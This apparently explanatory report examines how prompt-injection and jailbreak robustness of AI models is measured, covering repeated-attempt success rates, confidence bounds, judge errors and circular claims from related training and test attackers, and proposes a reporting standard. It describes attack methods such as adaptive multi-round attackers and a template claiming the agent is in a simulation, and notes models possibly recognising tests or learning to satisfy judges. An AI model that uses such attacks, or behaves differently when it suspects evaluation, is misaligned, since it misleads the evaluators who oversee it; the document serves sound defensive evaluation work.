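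Using an unrelated base model may not be enough, because models from different developers also share weaknesses. In the competition described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, one contestant's attack template told the agent that it was inside a simulation. With minor changes, the template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, suggests that such attacks may exploit a common weakness in how models follow instructions. Attacker models from different companies could also have learned similar habits from similar training, which is a good reason to include human attackers in a cross-test.

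## How much does a measured rate near zero prove?

Even with a well-chosen attacker, a model's attack success rate can be low or high depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. In 2025, Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections. The news site The Decoder reported that the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the attacks came from a platform where thousands of experts try to break leading models, and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several of them.

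### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-0.047)^k$. That gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate for ten attempts was slightly lower, at 33.6%, and the rate for a hundred was much lower, at 63%.

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the published figures. The real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how the shortfall could arise. After the first few dozen attempts, the attacker has broken most of the scenarios it can break.

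More generally, if $\theta$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-\theta)^k\big]$$

where the average runs over scenarios. For a given average $\theta$, this is highest when every scenario is equally easy to attack, so nobody can work out the success rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of cases that survive is then roughly

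$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. If $\alpha$ is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many survivors. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, they leave half. Two attacks with different values of $\alpha$ can therefore change places. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

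Such predictions depend on the assumed distribution. A Beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's rates for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for a hundred, well above the measured 63%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success follows a clean power law and argues for a different distribution. A developer worried about a thousand attempts should therefore test as close to a thousand as possible.

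Repeated attempts can also change which defence looks better. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a defence that instructs a model to assess each request before answering it. On one model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts at each request still succeeded on 12 of 100 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded on 10 against a separate classifier, even though it stopped only 95.6% of individual attempts. With SAGE, the model makes a new, partly random safety decision each time, so an attacker can repeat the same prompt until one decision is wrong.

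### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder covered this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Zero successes in a sample don't mean that the true rate is zero. If an attacker can break a share $p$ of all such scenarios, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

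$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if n independent cases produce no successes, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. Some researchers use a stricter 2.5% cut-off, which is why Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.6% for zero successes in 100. A tester would need about 6,000 independent cases without a success to support a rate as low as the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections.

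Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the bound shouldn't treat all 1,290 browser attempts as independent, which would lower it to 0.23%. The other results for Opus 5 show this clustering. The last column gives the share of scenarios the attacker would have broken if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected if all attempts were alike |
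|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Browser, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0% |

The first two rows have nearly the same success rate per attempt. In coding, the successes covered a third of the scenarios, while in computer use they all came from one scenario. A rate per attempt doesn't show whether a model has one bad weakness or many small ones.

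The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios like these 129 and to attacks like those Anthropic's professional red teamers used. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the web pages a browser agent will encounter.

The zero was measured on a product that runs Opus 5 with *auto mode* turned on. Auto mode scans incoming content for injections and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. With it, failures fell from 81 scenarios to one for Opus 4.8, an older model, and from 71 to none for Claude Mythos 5. The zero is therefore better evidence for auto mode than for Opus 5's own resistance. Without auto mode, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15% of scenarios.

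### Comparing 19 failures with 11

Small samples make comparisons between defenders even less certain. In the 40-task test by He and colleagues, one hardened agent failed on 19 tasks (47.5%) and another on 11 (27.5%). An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $n=40$, the measured difference between the two failure rates is 20 points, with an interval of −1 to 41 points. The intervals for the rates themselves are about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%.

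The formula treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, but both agents faced the same 40, so results for each task could settle the question. If the first agent failed all 11 tasks that the second failed, the agents differed on eight tasks, and the second did better on all eight. Two equally robust agents would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If the agents failed no tasks in common, they differed on 30 tasks, split 19 to 11, and equally robust agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

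Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which were considerable in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, so comparing two methods requires several defenders trained with each.

### What more samples can't fix

A larger sample makes the measured rate more precise, but it leaves the exploitability gap unchanged. The difference between the best attacker's success rate and the measured rate has two parts:

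$$\max_{A'}\mathrm{ASR}(A',D)-\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(A,D)=\underbrace{\max_{A'}\mathrm{ASR}(A',D)-\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)}_{\text{exploitability gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)-\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(A,D)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the rate in the sample. Sampling error typically halves when the sample size quadruples. The first part doesn't depend on the sample.

Suppose an email agent resists 98% of administrator impersonations but only 40% of attacks hidden in a document's formatting. If 2 of 100 impersonations succeed, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is about 0.6% to 7%. If 200 of 10,000 succeed, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. The larger sample makes the estimate for impersonations more precise, but an attacker who uses the formatting attack still succeeds 60% of the time.

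When OpenAI replayed human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 includes results for a newer Gray Swan collection of 1,130 human attacks in 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The rates for 15 attempts were 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Replaying the older attacks thousands more times would have made the zero look more certain without revealing these weaknesses. The three models also ranked in the same order as they did against Yin and colleagues' attacker, and in the opposite order to their ranking against GPT-Red.

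Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discusses 6,000 failed public attempts at an attack. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of independent attempts of the same kind. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### Curves instead of single rates

A developer can plot the success rate against the attacker's budget. The result depends on whether the budget counts queries or final attempts, because GPT-Red may query the defender many times while preparing a single final attempt.

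Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a test that counts only first attempts can miss. They matched Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attackers and defenders in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacker could revise its approach over up to 15 rounds, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous one.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
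|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 gives slightly higher rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. In both versions, scoring only the first round would have made all three models look almost invulnerable.

These rounds aren't independent attempts, because the attacker learns from its failures. In a separate experiment, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history succeeded in none, even though they also had 15 attempts. The attacker's successes also fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17 when the defender could remember earlier rounds.

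A model that looks relatively robust at first can still fail under a longer attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked every secret within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lasted longer but eventually leaked all three of its secrets.

Two attacks can use the same number of queries but different amounts of computation, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots jailbreak success against computation, including that used by the attacker, the target and the judge. Against one model with no safety training, a template attack and the gradient attack GCG both reached 100% within ten steps. But GCG needed over six times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50%, because it tries many possible changes at each step.

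Which of two models is more robust can depend on the attack and its budget. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained to resist attacks written in ordinary language. Against PAIR, which writes such attacks, the original was more robust at low budgets and the trained version at higher ones. After ten steps, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the trained version. GCG succeeded 36% of the time against the original and 67% against the trained version. A developer who tested only with ordinary-language attacks would have missed that the trained version was more vulnerable to GCG.

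### Telling a true plateau from a stuck attacker

When an attack's success rate stops rising with more computation, the remaining cases may be secure, or the attack may be too weak to break them. In one experiment, *Risk Under Pressure* used GCG to develop attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then tried them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15% despite more computation. This plateau shows only the limit of attacks transferred from a much smaller model. Attacks developed directly on Qwen3-8B might do better.

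The first check is whether the attacker's attempts still differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 attempts in their own test were effectively one attempt repeated, because the prompt and the target's random choices were both fixed. They let the target's replies vary and reran the tests. They recommend dividing the number of distinct replies for each case by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests after the fix. A low ratio doesn't always mean the test is faulty, since a filter that blocks every attack may return the same refusal each time.

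The next check is to change the attacker and see whether the plateau moves, as it did when Yin and colleagues gave PISmith more varied training tasks. A plateau is more convincing if several attackers that work differently all reach it. Running the same attacker against a weaker defender also helps. If its success rate levels off there too, while other attackers keep succeeding, it has probably run out of new attacks.

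Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, never succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in a computer-use test when the model could reason at length, even with 200 attempts. Without the extra reasoning, Shade succeeded 0.71% of the time with one attempt and 28.6% with 200. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy for the model when it could reason at length, and planned to develop stronger attacks.

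### How judging errors lower the rate

A rate near zero is also only as reliable as the judge. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge misses a share $m$ of the successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, the reported rate will be

$$p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

A lenient judge that misses 40% of successes turns a true attack success rate of 5% into a measured rate of 3%. If the judge misses every success of a particular kind, the measured rate for that kind can be zero no matter how often the attack works.

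Jain and colleagues found such zeros in their own results. In one scenario, a compliance assistant had to keep details about a company confidential. The main scoring rule detected no leaks, but it checked only one field of each reply and ignored text close to a refusal. A broader rule, which searched the whole reply, detected prohibited text in 11 of 15 contests against Opus 4.6 and 12 of 15 against Gemini. Across all 945 contests, the broader rule raised the number of successes from 108 to 152. The true number may lie in between, because some of the additional replies only repeated information the attacker had supplied.

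The measured rate also depends on what counts as success and which judge scores the replies. One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 67 of 100 requests when any harmful content counted, but on 24 when the reply had to contain usable details. Two automated judges disagreed by as much as 40 percentage points on some of the study's tests, and neither was consistently stricter.

A judge that counts too many attacks as successful is safer than one that counts too few. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, the judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes but missed almost no successful ones, so a low success rate from that judge is fairly trustworthy.

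Training a model against a good judge can make the judge unreliable. Suppose 30% of the model's answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. If training removes 90% of the harmful answers the judge catches and none of those it misses, the judge will flag 2.7% of answers as harmful. The true rate will be 5.7%, because the missed answers still make up 3% of the total. The judge now misses more than half of the harmful answers, up from 10%, although the judge itself hasn't changed. This could produce a discrepancy like the one Ge and colleagues found between their reward model and human raters. A tester has to check the judge on the finished defender's replies, since its accuracy on the original model's replies may no longer apply.

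### Passing for the wrong reason

A test case can't reveal a weakness if the model never sees the attack. If an email agent opens the message containing the injection in only half of the cases, a 4% success rate among the injections it reads will appear as 2%. When testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. For Opus 5, it chose scenarios in which the model would always see the attack.

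Software failures can have the same effect. Jain and colleagues ran a competition between attack and defence programs, and the defence with the lowest attack success rate lost 25 of 438 valid contests, or 5.7%. About half of all its contests ended in software failures, and counting those as successful defences would have cut the rate to under 3%.

A defender that refuses everything also has a low attack success rate, but a robust defender can still be helpful. In Jain and colleagues' competition, the median team answered 96.6% of harmless requests helpfully on the first try, and teams with low attack success rates were about as helpful as the others. That comparison is approximate, because a team's program may have changed between the two tests.

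The defender may also recognise that it is in a test and behave more carefully than usual. In a general audit of its behaviour, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of conversations, mostly when the situation was unusual or unrealistic. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity found cases where it seemed to consider a grader without mentioning one. A tester therefore can't rule out test recognition by reading the model's replies, and these results don't measure how much it lowers the success rate of prompt injections. A better check would compare failure rates for the same injections in copies of real inboxes and in obviously artificial ones.

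## What should a report state so that its robustness claim is not circular?

A low failure rate is easier to interpret when the developer also states who the attacker was, what it had learned from, how many tries it had, and who judged the results. The largest developers now publish some of this information, but more for some tests than for others.

### What developers disclose

Damianakis and Psounis point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. All three also use attackers that can respond to the model. The table compares five tests from recent reports.

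| Model | Attacks | Could they change in response to the model? | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker | Yes | Not stated; the result is an average per query |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions | No | Up to 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1,130 human attacks from Gray Swan | No | Up to 15 |
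| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan's benchmark | Accounts differ | Up to 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | A general adaptive attacker, and one limited to turn injection | Yes | Up to 150 |

OpenAI discloses that it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach with Astra, so readers can tell that Astra's 0.21% failure rate was measured using the training attacker or a closely related one.

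It is harder to tell whether the Gray Swan result is circular. OpenAI reports that the attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, which is independent of OpenAI, ran the test. But the attacks came from competition rounds held up to April 2026, before OpenAI released Astra in September, and OpenAI doesn't state whether Astra was trained on any attacks from those rounds. If it was, the 8.5% would be partly circular too.

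Google has also described training its models on automated attacks. SecurityWeek quotes its researchers as saying they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections "targeting sensitive information". In the main Gemini test that Shi and colleagues describe, the attacker also tries to steal private information, so the training and test attacks had the same goal. Even so, one adaptive attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8%. Publishing a figure like that is useful because it shows how much of the problem remains.

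Published accounts differ on whether the attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Argon were adaptive. Future AGI, which sells safeguards for AI applications, reports in *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026) that Google's result on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.7% across 15 "adaptive" attempts. Damianakis and Psounis write that Google replays a fixed set of attacks from the competition. If they are right, the 0.7% comes from old attacks, which tend to fail against newer, more robust models.

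Argon's 0.7% and Astra's 8.5% may not be comparable, because the two models may not have faced the same attacks. For example, with 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's report and 20.0% in Anthropic's. The attack collections differed, and the versions of Sol may have too, since OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of those models.

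Within a single report, OpenAI's tests of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks come closer to what a reader needs than its tests of prompt injection do. The jailbreak tests use held-out attackers, and OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreaks. For the adaptive attackers, it shows how the model's success rate changes with the number of attempts, counting a success only if the model resists every attempt. There is no obvious reason why OpenAI couldn't report prompt injection in the same way.

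Some developers disclose much less. The summary table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives one figure for prompt injection, an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo. The table doesn't specify the attack or the number of attempts. The rate is not suspiciously low, but readers would need both details to compare it with a later model's.

### What the published advice covers

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what the attacker may do, report accuracy with and without an attack, and publish their code and trained models. The last request suits research models, but a company that sells access to its model won't publish the weights, so outsiders can't simply repeat its tests. Rando and colleagues add that attacks on language models have less clearly defined goals than attacks on image classifiers, which makes results harder to compare even when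 researchers describe them fully.

Government testers have also argued for adaptive attacks. In January 2025, the US body now called CAISI reported on tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one developed with the UK's AI Security Institute succeeded 81%. CAISI also recommended repeating attack attempts and reporting results separately for each of the attacker's tasks.

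In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with both single prompts and longer conversations. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently and revealed different failures. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-prompt success rate may not be enough to base a security decision on.

Damianakis and Psounis argue that developers should report how many techniques worked, not only how often attacks succeeded. They cite results from the attack program ASPIRE, which searched for attacks in two ways. Refining attacks that already worked gave a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. Looking for new kinds of attack lowered the success rate slightly, to 40.0%, but found 81. A developer who saw only the success rates would choose the first search and miss most of the vulnerabilities that the second could find.

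Most of this advice concerns the attacker used in the test. To recognise a circular claim, a reader also needs to know about the attacker used in training and how it relates to the test attacker.

### A short reporting standard

These nine items would let a reader judge how much a robustness claim depends on the attacker used in training. The right-hand column gives a false claim that each item would help prevent.

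| What the developer should state | False claim it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which attackers supplied the training attacks, and what those attackers learned from | "A new attacker failed", when it is a close relative of the old one |
| What the developer held out: wording, tasks, settings, techniques or whole attackers | "The model resists unfamiliar attacks", when only the wording was new |
| How an attacker trained against the finished model did, and whether it succeeded often enough to learn | "Attackers can't beat this model", when none had the chance to study it |
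| Results for the worst attack family and setting, as well as the average | "The model resists prompt injection", when one kind usually works |
| Success rates at several attack budgets | "Attacks rarely succeed", when an attacker can keep trying |
| Who judged the attacks, by what rule, and whether the same judge helped train the model | "The harmful behaviour has gone", when the model has learned to satisfy the judge |
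| How often the model completes harmless tasks, with and without an attack | "The model is more secure", when it is only less useful |
| The number of independent scenarios, and a confidence interval | "The failure rate is zero", when the sample is too small to tell |
| Who else has tested the model, and with what access | "Outsiders confirmed the result", when they only reran the developer's attacks |

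If a developer trains an email agent against one attacker, then builds a second attacker by training it to imitate the first one's successful emails, the second may use the same few techniques, even though it has different weights and the agent has never faced it. The developer should therefore list the model each attacker started from, the attacks it imitated, the defenders it trained against and the rules used to reward it, which would usually take no more than a paragraph.

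Developers should name the settings they held out of training as well as the techniques. Damianakis and Psounis describe Anthropic's finding that teaching a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation. A test with dozens of new techniques would have missed this if every injection had arrived through a tool.

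A report should state the attack success rate in the worst setting, because an average across settings can mislead. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Averaging the two settings after 200 attempts gives about 39% without safeguards, which overstates the risk for that kind of coding and understates it for computer use. Anthropic reported the settings separately. It also separated the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards, which a developer has to do if the claim is about training.

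Developers should report the attack budget as both the number of attempts and the total computation, including the computation used to train the attacker, because attacks can differ widely in computation per attempt. In Damianakis and Psounis' tests, an attempt by PIMiner took about 24 times as much computation as one by AutoPI, with training included. A hundred attempts by AutoPI would therefore use less than half as much computation as ten by PIMiner.

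A report should also state what the attacker knows. AutoPI has access to the user's request to the agent when it writes each injection, information that a stranger sending an email rarely has. Damianakis and Psounis gave the attacker this advantage to expose as many weaknesses as possible. They caution that their rates are not estimates of the risk in ordinary use or upper bounds on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

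A report should state what counts as a successful attack. The competition behind Gray Swan's earlier attacks counted an attack as successful only if the agent hid it from the user, so an agent that sent the resignation letter and then mentioned it in its reply would have counted as resisting. This rule makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice, but it gives a lower failure rate than counting every letter sent. A developer could easily publish both rates.

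A report should state its sample size, including the number of scenarios. OpenAI's 8.5% figure for Astra is an average over scenarios, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attacks. If the 1,810 attacks covered 50 scenarios (a hypothetical number), an approximate 95% interval could be as wide as 1% to 16%. Treating all the attacks as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 7% to 10%.

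An outsider can catch mistakes in the software or the scoring by rerunning the developer's own attacks. To test whether the robustness claim is circular, the outsider also needs a new attacker, to find out whether the model resists anything other than those attacks.

### Rewriting a circular claim

OpenAI names GPT-Red when it reports Astra's results, but someone summarising them could easily write:

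> GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of indirect prompt injections.

This turns a result about one attacker into a claim about all of them. The published figures support a more careful version:

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, following the approach it developed for GPT-Red. In tests, 0.21% of GPT-Red's queries to the finished model succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also tested Astra, with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from competitions held before the model's release. An estimated 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not state whether it kept these attacks out of training. An attacker trained against Astra itself might succeed more often, but neither test used one.

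The longer version still credits OpenAI with a large improvement over its previous model, without suggesting that the improvement would be as large against every attacker. When space is short, naming the attacker matters most. TechRepublic did this in a few words by describing GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate as a rate for direct attacks generated by GPT-Red.

No rewording can turn these tests into evidence about attackers that learn from the finished model. For that, the developer would need another experiment. With invented results, the report might then read:

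> We trained the agent on attacks from one automated attacker, after removing every attack that used a story. After training ended, an outside company built three new attackers from unrelated base models and trained each against the finished agent for 500 GPU-hours. All three succeeded often enough to keep learning before their success rates levelled off. We then tested them on 300 new scenarios, 50 for each of six attack families, and counted a scenario as broken if any attacker succeeded. The attackers broke 12 scenarios (4%, 95% interval 2% to 7%) within ten attempts and 30 (10%, interval 7% to 14%) within a hundred. Attacks that used a story worked best, breaking 14 of 50 scenarios (28%, interval 17% to 42%) within a hundred attempts. A program that played no part in training judged the attacks, and two people checked its decisions. Without an attack, the agent completed 93% of harmless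 tasks, compared with 94% before it was trained on attacks. Under attack, it completed 90%.

These results would support a claim that the agent resists most attacks by new attackers that have had time to study it. They would also show that the agent is less well protected against stories, the one technique missing from its training. A headline of "96% secure" would leave out the two facts a customer most needs: persistence more than doubles the failure rate, and one family of attacks works more than a quarter of the time.

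### Would publishing attackers help criminals?

A developer can meet this standard by describing the attacker and its results, without releasing its weights or working attacks. Developers may reasonably keep a strong attacker private, because criminals could use it too. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red to the public, but it has published a good deal about how the attacker learned and how often it succeeds.

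Keeping an attacker secret can make a test more informative, because other developers can't train against it. But other researchers then can't find out how good the attacker is. Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for GPT-Red or for the search attacker that Nasr and colleagues used, so they left both out of their comparison. They released their own program and the attacks it generated, so others can repeat their work, but developers can also train on it.

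As a compromise, the developer could run its secret attacker against several models that an outside tester chooses, including some with known weaknesses. The tester could then report how often the attacker found those weaknesses without receiving a copy of the attacker. If the attacker missed most of them, its low success rate against the developer's new model would be weak evidence of robustness.

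### Do fresh attackers cost too much?

The cost depends on whether researchers must pay for access to the model. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training an attacker through three stages, as in *Climbing the Hill*, takes about 78 GPU-hours on their hardware, far less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-Red. But that estimate covers only models they could run themselves. They didn't test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

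Developers don't have to pay their own access fees, so they could run these tests themselves or give outsiders free access. Readers would probably learn more from the outsiders' tests, because a developer has little incentive to keep improving an attacker that makes its product look bad.

Seventy-eight GPU-hours won't always be enough, however. In Tseng and colleagues' work on Go, the new attackers took 5% to 26% as much computation as the defenders they were trained to beat, and a similar share would be expensive for a leading language model. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks may not be able to repeat such a test each time, but it could train fresh attackers against major releases and run cheaper checks on the versions in between, if it states which model each result belongs to. A developer that can't afford a fresh attacker can still publish its other results, but it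 should limit its claim to the attackers it used.

### Can anyone check a hidden test?

Developers can train on attacks that the tester publishes. If the tester keeps the attacks secret, readers have to trust that they were good and that the judge scored them correctly, even though a bad test could make every model look robust.

Releasing part of the test helps because outsiders can inspect the scenarios and scoring rules and try their own attacks. Gray Swan's public benchmark contains 41 scenarios and 95 attacks for 28 of them, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Most of the human attacks stay private, and OpenAI and Anthropic report results on collections of more than a thousand attacks. The tester could also publish each private collection after replacing it with a new one.

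The tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the test before the developer starts training, to show that nobody changed the test after seeing the results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the tester later releases the file, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. The hash wouldn't show that the attacks were good, so a second tester with private access should examine a sample of them and rescore some of the model's replies.

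These arrangements work only if the testers are free to publish unfavorable results. A testing company may hesitate to embarrass the developers who hire it, so the agreement should let it publish without the developer's approval, after a delay for fixing dangerous weaknesses. The testers also need enough access to make a fair attempt. For example, OpenAI let the training attacker for its browser agent read the agent's full reasoning. An outside attacker without that access might fail where the training attacker would have succeeded, so a report should state what each attacker could see.
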